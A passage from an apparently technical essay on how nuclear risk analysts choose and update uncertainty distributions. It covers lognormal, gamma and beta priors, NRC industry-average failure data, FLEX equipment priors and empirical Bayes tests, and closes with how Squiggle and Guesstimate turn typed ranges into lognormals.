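The correlation can also change which accidents an analyst considers. Large PRAs contain too many combinations of failures to keep them all, so analysts discard those whose probability falls below a cutoff, which Martz and colleagues set at 10⁻⁶. If two valves each have a mean failure probability of 0.0005, the product of the means is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the analyst discards the pair. But if the valves share the same uncertain failure probability, with a lognormal distribution and an error factor of 10, the mean probability that both fail is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the cutoff. A later simulation cannot correct the mistake, because the pair is no longer in the model. Bohn and colleagues suggested a second screening in which the analyst replaces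 p² or p³ with p, to avoid discarding any combination of similar components too early.

One example suggests that the correlation may have little effect on a plant's total core damage frequency. Choi (2018), in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, examined a model with 24,083 minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that lead to core damage. About 15% of them contained correlated events. Including the correlation raised the core damage frequency from 1.093 × 10⁻⁶ per year to an exact mean of 1.103 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of about 0.9%. This is smaller than the variation between simulation runs of 100,000 trials each, whose means had a standard deviation of 1.2%.

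Choi also approximated the whole distribution with a lognormal that had the same mean and variance as the sum of the cut sets. This gave an error factor of 22.8, while the simulations gave 4.5. Martz and colleagues had found that a similar approximation worked well for the Arkansas trees. A likely reason Choi's failed is that a few very uncertain cut sets can dominate the variance of a sum while contributing little to its 95th percentile.

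One plant model cannot show that the correlation is generally negligible, and a US standard that Choi summarises requires analysts to account for it when it is significant. But its effect on the total may be small in other models too, because PRAs usually include a separate basic event for a common cause that disables redundant components together, and this event is often much more probable than the components failing separately. In the earlier example of two backup pumps, the probability of losing both through separate failures was 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. A shared lognormal with an error factor of 10 would raise the mean to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is only a ninth of the 10⁻⁴ probability of a fault that disables both. In a model without such an event, no larger term masks the effect of the correlation, so the result for redundant components can depend almost entirely on the assumed tail.

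## The NRC handbook of 2003: gamma and beta priors

The tails of a distribution affect both the chance that two similar components will both fail and the result of updating the distribution with a plant's own record. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) gave the NRC's analysts methods for such updates, with gamma distributions for failure rates and beta distributions for demand failure probabilities. Harry Martz, who wrote the handbook with six others, had led the Arkansas comparison and had objected to broadening the 1975 ranges. Idaho National Laboratory's *Other Documents*, a web page updated in May 2024, still lists the handbook among the methods behind the laboratory's reviews of operating experience.

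### Which inputs get which distribution

Smith and Koonce's NRC course, *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (2015), used the handbook as its reference. Most of the course uses one example, in which a system runs on grid power and has two emergency diesel generators. If the grid fails, either generator is enough, but it has to start and run for six hours.

The analyst uses gamma priors for the frequency of losing the grid and for the rate at which a running generator fails, and a beta prior for the probability that a generator fails to start.

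Smith and Koonce preferred Bayesian methods partly because the ordinary estimate of a rate, failures divided by time, is zero when nothing has failed. Ordinary confidence intervals are also hard to carry through a fault tree, whereas a computer can draw values directly from a posterior distribution. Their students updated gamma and beta priors in a spreadsheet. They used an online calculator for lognormal priors, which are not conjugate.

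### Beta priors in 1979

These alternatives to the lognormal are much older than the handbook. *Bayesian Analysis of Component Failure Data* (Shultis, Tillman and colleagues, 1979), a Kansas State University report for the NRC published four years after the Reactor Safety Study, used beta distributions for demand failure probabilities and included a section on gamma priors.

According to Shultis and colleagues, the 1975 group chose the lognormal because it seemed to fit the sparse data adequately. Shultis and colleagues thought it might not remain adequate as failure data accumulated. They also wanted analysts to calculate a distribution's parameters from failure records instead of setting them by judgement. The beta suited this approach because it can take many shapes, some similar to a lognormal.

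They compared four ways of fitting a beta distribution to the records of a group of components, using simulated data and data from diesel generators at nuclear plants. The simplest method gave the beta the same mean and variance as the observed failure fractions. It had the smallest errors in small samples and almost always produced an answer. The other three sometimes failed or gave very unrealistic parameters when there were ten components or fewer.

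The simplest method also gave the most cautious distributions. A likely reason is that observed failure fractions vary by chance even when the components are equally reliable, and this method treats that variation as real differences in reliability. Gentillon's later calculation for failure rates subtracted the chance variation.

### Updating a failure rate

If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the number of failures n in a time t follows a Poisson distribution. Its probability is

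P(n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

A gamma prior with parameters α and β has a density proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions. Factors that do not contain λ disappear when the result is rescaled, which leaves

λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) × λⁿ e^(−λt) = λ^(α+n−1) e^(−(β+t)λ).

This has the same form as the prior, so the posterior is gamma(α + n, β + t), which an analyst can find with two additions. The prior has the same effect as an earlier record of α failures in β hours.

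The posterior mean is (α + n)/(β + t), which can also be written as a weighted average:

posterior mean = [β/(β + t)] × prior mean + [t/(β + t)] × n/t.

The weight on the prior depends only on the two lengths of time, β and t. It stays the same however many failures occur.

Suppose a pump's failure rate has a gamma prior with a mean of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a shape parameter α of 0.5. Since the mean is α/β, β is 50,000 hours. If the pump then runs for 100,000 hours, the prior has a weight of one third in the posterior mean and the pump's record has a weight of two thirds.

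- With no failures, the posterior mean is 0.5/150,000, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- With one failure, it is 1.5/150,000, or 10⁻⁵, the same as the prior mean.
- With two failures, it is 2.5/150,000, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th depends only on the shape parameter, which increases with each failure but not with observation time. In the prior, this ratio is nearly 1,000. After 100,000 hours without a failure, both percentiles fall to a third of their old values, so the ratio is unchanged. Two failures raise the shape parameter to 2.5 and lower the ratio to about 10.

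### Updating a demand failure probability

The calculation for a component that acts on demand is almost the same. If each demand fails independently with probability p, the probability of n failures in d demands is proportional to pⁿ(1 − p)^(d−n). This is the binomial distribution. A beta prior has a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and the product is

p^(α+n−1) (1 − p)^(β+d−n−1).

The analyst adds the n failures to α and the d − n successes to β, so the posterior is beta(α + n, β + d − n), with mean (α + n)/(α + β + d). Here the prior counts as α failures and β successes.

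### The Jeffreys prior

An analyst with no particular prior in mind still has to choose α and β. One common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to add as little information as possible.

Using a flat distribution to express ignorance requires choosing a scale, because a distribution that is flat for λ is not flat for log λ or √λ. *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood 1994), a short report for the NRC, explains how the Jeffreys prior determines the scale. The prior is flat on the scale where the random error in an estimate has about the same size everywhere. For a count of failures, this is the square root scale. A count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10, and one that averages 400 by about 20, but their square roots both vary by about 0.5.

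A flat distribution for √λ corresponds to a density for λ proportional to λ^(−1/2). This is a gamma density with α = 0.5 and β = 0, equivalent to half a failure in zero operating time. It is improper because its total probability is infinite, but it gives a proper posterior as soon as there is any operating time. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the posterior mean is 0.5/100,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

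For a demand failure probability, the Jeffreys prior is beta(0.5, 0.5), equivalent to half a failure in one demand. Its mean is 0.5, which is far too high for safety equipment. The prior's half a failure is irrelevant after a thousand demands, but after two demands without a failure the posterior mean is still 0.5/3, or 17%.

Atwood acknowledged that a noninformative prior is easy to defend, which matters because people with different agendas will challenge a risk assessment. But Atwood thought it "ridiculous" to start by assuming that a standby system is out of service half the time and fails to start half the time when it is available.

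### A prior with a chosen mean

Analysts often know roughly how reliable a component is without being able to justify a whole distribution. For this case Atwood proposed the constrained noninformative prior, in which the analyst chooses the mean and makes the distribution as flat as possible on the Jeffreys scale. For a failure rate with a chosen mean λ₀, the result is

gamma(0.5, 1/(2λ₀)).

The pump's prior above was one of these. It is equivalent to observing half a failure in a time of 1/(2λ₀), which is 50,000 hours if λ₀ is 10⁻⁵ per hour. On the square-root scale, the prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, so the density on that scale falls slowly at first and then quickly.

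The equivalent prior for a demand failure probability is not a beta distribution, so Atwood tabulated the beta distributions with the same mean and variance.

| Chosen mean | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.342 | 3.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.485 | 48.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 498 |

The approximation is good enough for most purposes. When the chosen mean is 0.1, the exact prior puts 95.7% of its probability below the beta's 95th percentile. In Atwood's checks, the gap at that percentile was largest for a mean of 0.3, where the exact prior puts 93.2% of its probability below it.

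Suppose an analyst expects a valve to fail on 1% of demands. After 50 demands without a failure, the posterior mean is 0.485/98.5, or 0.5%. If the valve instead fails on two of the 50 demands, the posterior mean is 2.485/98.5, or 2.5%, compared with an observed fraction of 4%.

The constrained prior is noninformative except for its mean, which carries more information when it is low. If an analyst chooses a mean of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a very reliable component, the prior is equivalent to half a failure in 5 million hours. If one failure occurs in the next 100,000 hours, the observed rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the posterior mean is only 1.5/5,100,000, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the chosen mean was a hundred times too low, the analyst will need many more failures to discover the error. Atwood noted that when the mean is estimated from data, the prior should also reflect the uncertainty in that estimate,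 and pointed to a published method for widening the prior.

### Seven years that all looked worse than average

Atwood tested both priors on boiling-water reactors' high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into the reactor vessel when its water level is low. The NRC wanted to know whether the system's reliability had changed between 1987 and 1993.

The system can fail because it is out of service for maintenance, does not start, or stops running too soon. Operators can sometimes correct the last two problems in time. Atwood divided these possibilities into six events, each with its own data. Over all seven years, for example, the system was out of service on 1 of 63 unplanned demands and failed to keep running on 7 of 167 demands and tests.

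With the Jeffreys prior and the combined records, the probability that the system would fail on demand was 5.8%, with a 90% range of 2.4% to 10.3%. Nearly half of this came from cases in which the system stopped and operators could not restart it. The evidence on restarts was very thin, with two failures in three attempts.

Statistical tests found no significant difference between the years for any of the six events. But when Atwood applied the Jeffreys prior to each year separately, every year came out worse than the seven years combined. Atwood called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. For each event, the prior had moved the estimate towards 50%, and a single year had too few demands to offset this.

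The effect was strongest in 1993, when there were only two unplanned demands. The system was available both times, but the Jeffreys prior gives a 17% probability that it would be out of service, compared with 2.3% from the combined records. As a result, 1993 appeared to be the worst year.

Atwood then used constrained priors with means from the combined records. The prior for being out of service is roughly beta(0.46, 19.3), and the posterior mean after two demands without a failure is 2.1%. The yearly results were now close to the combined figure, and 1993 was one of the better years. Operators had no failures in five attempts to correct a failed start. Atwood printed the prior mean for this type of failure as 9.1%, but the correct value is 0.5/6, or 8.3%, which matches the parameters used in the calculation.

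The new results are much more plausible, but they are not an independent check on the combined figure. The combined records include each year's data, so Atwood used those data twice. Under such a prior, a year with few demands will always resemble the average. The figures for 1993 are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the system was that year.

### A lognormal with the same mean

The constrained prior for a failure rate looks very similar to a lognormal with an error factor of 10 if an analyst compares only the mean and the 95th percentile. The table gives the percentiles of both distributions as multiples of their common mean.

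| Percentile | Gamma, shape 0.5 | Lognormal, error factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| 50th | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 95th | 3.84 | 3.75 |
| 99th | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| 99.9th | 10.8 | 28 |

The 95th percentiles differ by about 2%. A lognormal's 95th percentile can be at most 3.87 times its mean, and it reaches that limit at an error factor of about 15. Measured by this ratio, the gamma prior is almost as wide as a lognormal can be.

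The 5th percentiles of the two distributions differ by a factor of nearly ten. For the pump with a mean of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the 5th percentile is one failure in about 300 years with the lognormal and one in about 2,900 years with the gamma. Few engineers would claim to know that a pump could be so reliable. The gamma's low value follows from its shape parameter, and it makes little difference to a risk estimate until the analyst updates the prior with a long failure-free record.

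Above the 95th percentile the order is reversed, and the lognormal has the higher values, as it did in the Arkansas comparison.

### Why a lognormal needs numerical work

The density of a lognormal prior is proportional to (1/λ) exp[−(ln λ − μ)²/(2σ²)]. When an analyst multiplies this by λⁿe^(−λt), the exponent contains both (ln λ)² and λ. The product is not a lognormal or any other standard distribution, and its mean has no simple formula. The analyst has to sum the product over a grid of possible rates or use simulation.

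The table shows how this works on a coarse grid of seven rates, spaced one standard deviation apart on the logarithmic scale. The lognormal prior has a mean of 10⁻⁵ per hour and an error factor of 10, so its median is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The pump has run for 100,000 hours without failing.

| Rate per hour | Prior weight | Probability of no failures | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
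| 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.054 | 0.977 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.242 | 0.912 | 0.221 | 0.365 |
| 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.399 | 0.687 | 0.274 | 0.453 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.242 | 0.218 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.054 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The products sum to 0.605, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior weights. Multiplying each rate by its posterior weight and adding the results gives a posterior mean of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A finer grid gives the same mean to two significant figures.

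This was inconvenient when an analyst had hundreds of components and slow computers, but it is a weak reason to avoid the lognormal today, since a spreadsheet can do the calculation quickly. Conjugate priors still let a reader check an update by hand and see how much the prior contributed.

### Records that the prior did not lead anyone to expect

The gamma and lognormal priors give almost the same posterior mean when the pump has not failed, but the means differ more when it fails much more often than expected. The next table gives the posterior means after 100,000 hours, in failures per million hours. Both priors have a mean of 10, so the analyst expects one failure in that time.

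| Failures | Observed rate | Posterior mean, gamma | Posterior mean, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| 5 | 50 | 37 | 39 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 84 |
| 20 | 200 | 137 | 180 |

With the gamma, the prior mean always has a weight of one third, but with the lognormal its weight falls as the record becomes more surprising, to about 17% after 10 failures and 10% after 20. The gamma gives so little probability to a rate of 200 per million hours, which is 20 times the mean, that even 20 failures leave the estimate well below the observed rate. The lognormal's heavier upper tail gives such rates more probability, so the posterior can move close to the observed rate. Before the pump runs, the chance of exactly 20 failures is about 0.002% with the gamma and 0.03% with the lognormal.

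The better response depends on why the record is surprising. If the prior came from pumps in clean water and this one handles silt, the record is more informative than the prior, and the lognormal gives the more accurate estimate. If a technician logged one fault 20 times, the gamma limits how much the error distorts the estimate. An analyst who sees 20 failures where one was expected should check both the prior and the record before relying on any posterior.

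The lower tail has a similar effect on components that rarely fail. After a million hours without a failure, the posterior mean is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with the gamma prior and 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ with the lognormal prior. The gamma prior gives much more probability to extremely low rates, which a long failure-free record makes more credible. The lognormal is the more cautious choice here, although the two priors have the same mean and nearly the same 95th percentile.

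### Converting a lognormal into a gamma

Many older tables give a median and an error factor, and an analyst who wants a simple update may try to replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution. Matching moments, so that both distributions have the same mean and variance, is the obvious method, but it works badly for wide distributions.

The variance of a lognormal is its mean squared times exp(σ²) − 1. The variance of a gamma is its mean squared divided by α. Setting them equal gives

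α = 1 / (exp(σ²) − 1).

α is 0.164 for an error factor of 10 and 0.014 for an error factor of 30. The next table compares the converted prior with the original after the pump has run for 100,000 hours without failing. The prior mean is 10⁻⁵ per hour in every row.

| Error factor | α after conversion | Posterior mean, lognormal | Posterior mean, converted gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.78 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
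| 10 | 0.164 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 0.014 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The conversion is harmless at an error factor of 3. At an error factor of 10 it makes the estimated failure rate too low by a factor of 2.4, and at 30 by a factor of 12. These errors understate the risk, and the analyst gets no warning because the two priors have exactly the same mean and variance.

The variance of a wide lognormal comes mostly from very high rates that are very unlikely. The gamma has a thinner upper tail, so it can match the lognormal's mean and variance only if most of its probability is close to zero. With an error factor of 10, replacing the lognormal with the matching gamma lowers the median from 38% of the mean to 6%, and the 5th percentile from one failure in 300 years to one in about 250 million years. A record with no failures then appears to confirm that the pump almost never fails,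 although the people who set the original range did not believe this.

Matching the mean and the 95th percentile works much better. For an error factor of 10, it gives a shape parameter close to 0.5, as in the constrained prior. With a shape of exactly 0.5, the posterior mean after the failure-free record is within 2% of the lognormal's. The match is poorer if the pump fails often, because the gamma still has the thinner upper tail. After 20 failures, the gamma's posterior mean is about a quarter too low, and the analyst would do better to keep the lognormal and update it on a grid.

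## The NRC's industry-average failure data since 2007

Since 2007, the NRC has used gamma and beta distributions instead of lognormals to describe component failures in its own risk models of the operating US nuclear plants. It made the change when it updated the data. Most of the earlier inputs reflected equipment performance around 1990 or before, and reliability had since improved. The NRC's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007) covered 171 combinations of component and failure mode, mostly with data from 1998 to 2002. Two of its five authors, Eide and Gentillon, had compiled tables of error factors in the early 1990s.

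### The reasons for leaving the lognormal

In the foreword Brian Sheron, the NRC's research director, called the lognormal the preferred distribution of past PRAs. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave four reasons for replacing it:

- Beta and gamma distributions are about as flexible as the lognormal.
- They are "natural choices" if failures on demand follow a binomial distribution and failures over time follow a Poisson distribution.
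- Their limits match those of probabilities and rates.
- They are conjugate priors, so a plant can update them with simple equations.

The beta, gamma and lognormal families are equally flexible. The limits on possible values favour the beta over the lognormal, but the gamma has the same limits as the lognormal. The "natural choices" argument is mostly about convenience. Binomial and Poisson distributions describe how often a component fails if its failure probability or rate is known. The beta or gamma has to represent how that probability or rate varies between plants, which the binomial and Poisson don't describe. The gamma suits Poisson data because it is conjugate, which is the same as the fourth reason.

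The analysts tried to find out which family of distributions fitted best. Often more than 90% of the components of a given type had no failures, and the attempts gave "inconclusive results as to which types of distributions were most appropriate". The change made updating easier and kept failure probabilities below 1, but it is not evidence that failure rates follow a gamma distribution more closely than a lognormal.

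### From plant records to a distribution

Most of the failure records came from a database to which more than 100 plants report. Plant staff estimated the demands and running hours, typically from about 18 months of experience. The analysts corrected obvious mistakes, such as running times of more than 24 hours a day, and then grouped similar components by plant.

Where plants differed measurably, the analysts used empirical Bayes. They assumed that each plant has its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. The probability that a plant has x failures in T hours is then

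P(x) = [Γ(α + x) / (x! Γ(α))] × [β/(β + T)]^α × [T/(β + T)]^x,

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the plants and searches for the α and β that make the product largest.

Such differences appear in the data on motor-driven pumps that normally run. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), the third update of the 2007 data, reports that these pumps failed to keep running 129 times across 102 plants between 2006 and 2020. Half the plants had no failures. If every plant had the same failure rate and similar running hours, about 28% would have had none. The fitted gamma distribution implies about 38%, which is closer, and unequal running hours could explain some of the remaining gap.

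Empirical Bayes does not always produce a result, so the 2007 analysts had two alternatives. If there were plenty of failures but no sign of differences between plants, they updated the Jeffreys prior with the pooled record. For n failures, this gives a gamma distribution with α = n + 0.5, which is narrow when n is large. If there were too few failures for empirical Bayes, they used a simplified constrained noninformative prior. It has the same mean, (n + 0.5)/T for a rate, but α stays at 0.5 regardless of n.

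For standby equipment, the 2007 analysts also separated the first hour of running from later hours, because failure rates fell sharply after that hour. Across nine component types, the later rate was typically about a sixteenth of the first-hour rate. For emergency diesel generators, they found 50 failures in 59,875 hours of running beyond the first hour, with a mean failure rate of 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The 1975 range for diesels applied to the whole run, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

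### A minimum shape parameter, and its removal

Empirical Bayes sometimes gave a very small α, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised any value below 0.3 to 0.3. The table shows why, for a component with a mean failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in 23 years of continuous running.

| α | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One failure in 5,800 years | One in 5.9 years |
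| 0.3 | One in 213,000 years | One in 5.0 years |
| 0.2 | One in 22 million years | One in 4.4 years |
| 0.1 | One in 38 trillion years | One in 3.9 years |

The analysts considered the 5th percentiles for α = 0.2 and α = 0.1 unrealistic. The limit of 0.3 is still a judgement, because there are no grounds for its 5th percentile either, which is one pump failure in 213,000 years. The limit leaves the mean unchanged but gives the industry average more weight when a plant updates it with its own record. For this component, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 raises β from 20,000 to 60,000 hours, so the industry average counts for three times as many hours.

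Ma and colleagues report that later analysts dropped both the limit and the simplified constrained prior. The wide distributions were meant to let a plant's own data dominate an update, but the NRC mainly uses them directly in its models, where they made the core damage frequency too uncertain. Analysts now use the Jeffreys result for the whole industry if empirical Bayes fails or puts the 5th percentile more than four orders of magnitude below the mean.

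The change in method can affect the published uncertainty far more than new data do. In 2007, the rate at which motor-operated valves move when they should not had a mean of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, based on 14 failures, and an error factor of 8.4. In the 2020 update, the mean is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, based on 41 failures, and the error factor is 1.3. The mean fell by less than half, but the 95th percentile fell by a factor of five. With the old method, the 95th percentile would also have fallen by less than half.

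The new rule is hard to defend when plants differ. A very small α can mean that failures are concentrated at a few plants, but the replacement assumes that all plants share one rate. Check valves, for example, had 58 small internal leaks at 30 of 104 plants. If leaks were equally likely at every plant, about 45 plants would have had at least one. Some plants have more valves than others, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Yet the published distribution is a Jeffreys result with an error factor of 1.2. It describes uncertainty about the industry average and is much too narrow as a prior for a single plant.

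### Two pumps from 2007 to 2020

For motor-driven pumps that normally run, both editions used empirical Bayes, so their distributions are easier to compare. The rates are failures to keep running per million hours, and the 2007 percentiles are calculated from the published α and β.

| | 2007 report | 2020 update |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 1998–2002 | 2006–2020 |
| Failures | 87 | 129 |
| Running hours | 19.6 million | 56.8 million |
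| Mean | 4.54 | 2.26 |
| 5th percentile | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 95th percentile | 11.4 | 5.38 |
| Error factor | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The mean halved, a larger change than chance would normally produce with this many failures. Reclassification may explain some of the change. The number of running pumps in the data fell from 758 to 650, while the number of standby pumps rose from 887 to 1,311, so analysts probably moved some pumps from running to standby.

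The error factor hardly changed, although the running time almost tripled. The 129 failures are enough to estimate the industry's average rate to within about 15%. The distribution is much wider because it describes variability between plants, which more data do not remove. The 1975 ranges combined this variability with uncertainty about the average.

The data on standby turbine-driven pumps are less reassuring. The 2007 analysts saw no failures in 6,803 hours of running beyond the first hour. They gave the failure rate a mean of 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and a 95th percentile of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. The 2020 update has 17 failures in 4,454 hours and a mean 86 times higher, at 6.4 × 10⁻³. Even at the old 95th percentile, 4,454 hours would produce about 1.3 failures on average. For a pump that must run for 24 hours, the expected chance of failure after the first hour rises from 0.2% to about 12%.

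The way analysts divided failures and hours between the first hour and later ones is a more likely cause than the pumps becoming that much worse. The records rarely showed how long a pump had been running when it failed, so the 2007 analysts estimated the number of first-hour failures and subtracted it from the total. If the result was negative, they recorded zero. The gamma distribution did not allow for the possibility that this count was wrong, and a lognormal with the same mean would not have helped, because its 95th percentile cannot be much higher than the gamma's.

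Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, a web page last reviewed in January 2025, lists the 2020 update as the most recent. That update used a 15-year window, partly in response to industry comments. The 2010 and 2015 updates had both used data starting in 1998, so they gave more weight to older performance.

### Borrowed data for portable equipment

US plants also keep portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment, for external events more extreme than the plant was designed for. Some of these machines have few records, so the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group proposed "weakly informed" priors based on permanently installed equipment. Its analysts took the industry distribution for a similar installed component, multiplied the mean and standard deviation by four, and widened the result with a further variance factor. They then updated this prior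 with the portable equipment's record. They used this method for failures to start when the record had fewer than 50 demands, and for failures to run when it had fewer than 100 hours.

In *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data*, Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues (2020) reviewed a draft of this work for the NRC and judged the distributions "deficient" for use in risk assessments. The owners' group had not justified the factor of four. It had adjusted the variance factor by looking at the posterior, so the prior depended on the same data that later updated it. It had also made a calculation error in fitting the beta distributions.

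The reviewers suggested checking the borrowed data against types of portable equipment with longer records. The figures in their review allow a rough check of the factor of four. The table compares the observed failure rates of portable diesel-driven equipment with the means for installed equipment.

| Portable equipment | Failures to start | Ratio to installed | Failures while running | Ratio to installed |
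|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-voltage generators | 67 in 2,346 demands | 10 | 12 in 4,086 hours | 1.9 |
| Medium-pressure centrifugal pumps | 24 in 1,659 demands | 7 | 12 in 2,469 hours | 5 |
| Low-pressure centrifugal pumps | 40 in 1,666 demands | 11 | 9 in 1,424 hours | 6 |

A multiplier of four is reasonable for running failures but too low for starting failures. The error matters most where there are no data to correct it. The owners' group had no records for low-pressure diesel-driven positive displacement pumps, so it estimated their figures by multiplying those for installed pumps by four.

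These priors were also stronger than their name suggests. Low-voltage portable generators failed to start on 2 of 27 demands, and the owners' group gave them a posterior mean of 2.4%. That result implies a prior equivalent to about 1.2 failures in 108 demands, four times as many demands as were actually recorded. The Jeffreys prior would give a posterior mean of 8.9%. The medium-voltage generators failed on 2.9% of demands, so the owners' group's estimate may be closer to the truth than the Jeffreys estimate, despite the group's method. An analyst could reach a similar figure more defensibly by using the medium-voltage record as the prior.

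Gentillon and colleagues also compared the priors with the Jeffreys prior and with constrained noninformative priors. For running failures, all the alternatives gave wider 90% ranges. The Jeffreys prior always gave the most cautious results.

The objection to using data twice also applies to empirical Bayes, because a plant that updates the industry distribution with its own record may already have contributed that record to the prior. The objection is weaker here because one plant among about a hundred usually contributes little, whereas the owners' group had tuned each prior on the entire record it then used for the update.

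### Testing the estimates on later failures

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested nine methods on their ability to predict failures. They used NRC data on five types of component, estimated each plant's failure rate from 1998 to 2000, and compared the estimates with the rates observed from 2001 to 2015. Their measure of error for N plants was

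error = √[(1/N) × Σ(estimated rateᵢ − later rateᵢ)²].

Three methods were the most accurate: a form of empirical Bayes that assumes no particular family for the prior, the James–Stein estimator (which moves each plant's estimate towards the average), and the industry average itself. Their errors were sometimes about half those from using each plant's own observed rate. Several empirical Bayes methods that assume a gamma prior, as the NRC does, were in a middle group along with the plants' own rates, and the noninformative priors did worst.

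A statistical test had clearly shown that the plants differed, but the industry average still did well, probably because three years is too short to measure a plant's own rate. The 2007 figures for running motor-driven pumps imply only about half a failure per plant in that time, so most plants would have an observed rate of zero and a few would have one that was far too high.

Gribok and colleagues found that their best empirical Bayes method was more accurate on average than the plant's own rate, but less accurate for 33 of 99 plants with motor-driven pumps. Over all five components, it was less accurate in 75 of 218 cases. The method can be much less accurate for a plant with an unusually high failure rate, which is the plant a regulator most needs to identify.

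The 2007 gamma distribution for running pumps shows how this happens. Suppose a plant's true rate is at the 95th percentile, 11.4 failures per million hours. In three years its pumps would run for about 117,000 hours and fail 1.3 times on average. The posterior mean would then be

(1.66 + 1.34)/(364,500 + 117,000) = 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or little more than half the true rate. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised analysts to check that a plant's record is consistent with the industry distribution before combining them, but with one or two failures such a check will rarely detect a problem.

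The test provides limited evidence about distributions. Gribok and colleagues did not try a lognormal prior. They also compared only single estimates, so their results do not show whether 90% ranges contain the later rate 90% of the time. Finally, they treated the later rates as the true rates, although some are based on few failures and equipment may have improved in the meantime.

### Where lognormals and error factors remain

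Nuclear analysts still use lognormals. Smith and Koonce's 2015 NRC course taught analysts to update lognormal priors, and Choi's 2018 method for correlated failures was designed for lognormal inputs. EPRI's 2013 guidelines for the industry's data analysts covered gamma and beta priors as well as nonconjugate priors, a class that includes the lognormal.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took most of its frequencies for pipe breaks and other rare losses of cooling water from a study of expert estimates, but its models express them as gamma distributions, like those of other initiating events. A reader therefore can't tell from the type of distribution whether an input came from failure records or expert opinion.

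Analysts still assigned some widths by rule after switching from lognormal to gamma distributions. Large leaks are too rare to count reliably, so Ma and colleagues multiplied the mean rate of small external leaks by 0.07, a multiplier the 2007 analysts had based on limited data, and set α to 0.3. For a motor-driven pump, this gives a mean of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ large leaks per hour and an error factor of 18.8. The error factor is the same for large leaks from every component in the tables, much as Blanton and Eide gave sparse data an error factor of 10.

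The data cover equipment failures, maintenance and initiating events within the plant, but not operators' mistakes or earthquakes. They therefore do not replace the error factors that Swain and Guttmann's handbook assigns to human error.

Ma and colleagues still print an error factor beside each beta and gamma distribution, but it measures only the spread above the median. For the large pump leak, the 95th percentile is 18.8 times the median, while the median is about 2,300 times the 5th percentile. An analyst who uses the median and error factor to define a lognormal gets a mean about 20% too high, which hardly matters, but a 5th percentile more than a hundred times too high.

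## Ranges entered as lognormal distributions in effective-altruist models

The NRC's analysts now fit most of their distributions to failure counts. Analysts in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often have no such data. Many of them type a low and a high value, such as "5 to 10", into software that turns the range into a lognormal distribution. The arithmetic is the same as in 1975, but their ranges usually come from one person's intuition.

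### How the software reads "a to b"

Squiggle is a small programming language for estimates of this kind, made by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit. According to Squiggle's *Introduction*, QURI gets most of its money from effective-altruist donors. Squiggle's *Dist* reference page defines "to" as shorthand for a lognormal whose 5th and 95th percentiles are the two numbers it joins, so "5 to 10" has a median of 7.1 and an error factor of 1.4. Both numbers must be greater than zero.

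Guesstimate, an older tool that works like a spreadsheet, can turn the same typed range into a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution. According to *Input Types* in its documentation, the normal and lognormal treat the range as a 90% interval, while the uniform treats it as the full range of possible values. The lognormal needs two positive bounds. The documentation recommends it for a quantity that must be positive and is equally likely to be some multiple above or below the middle of the range.

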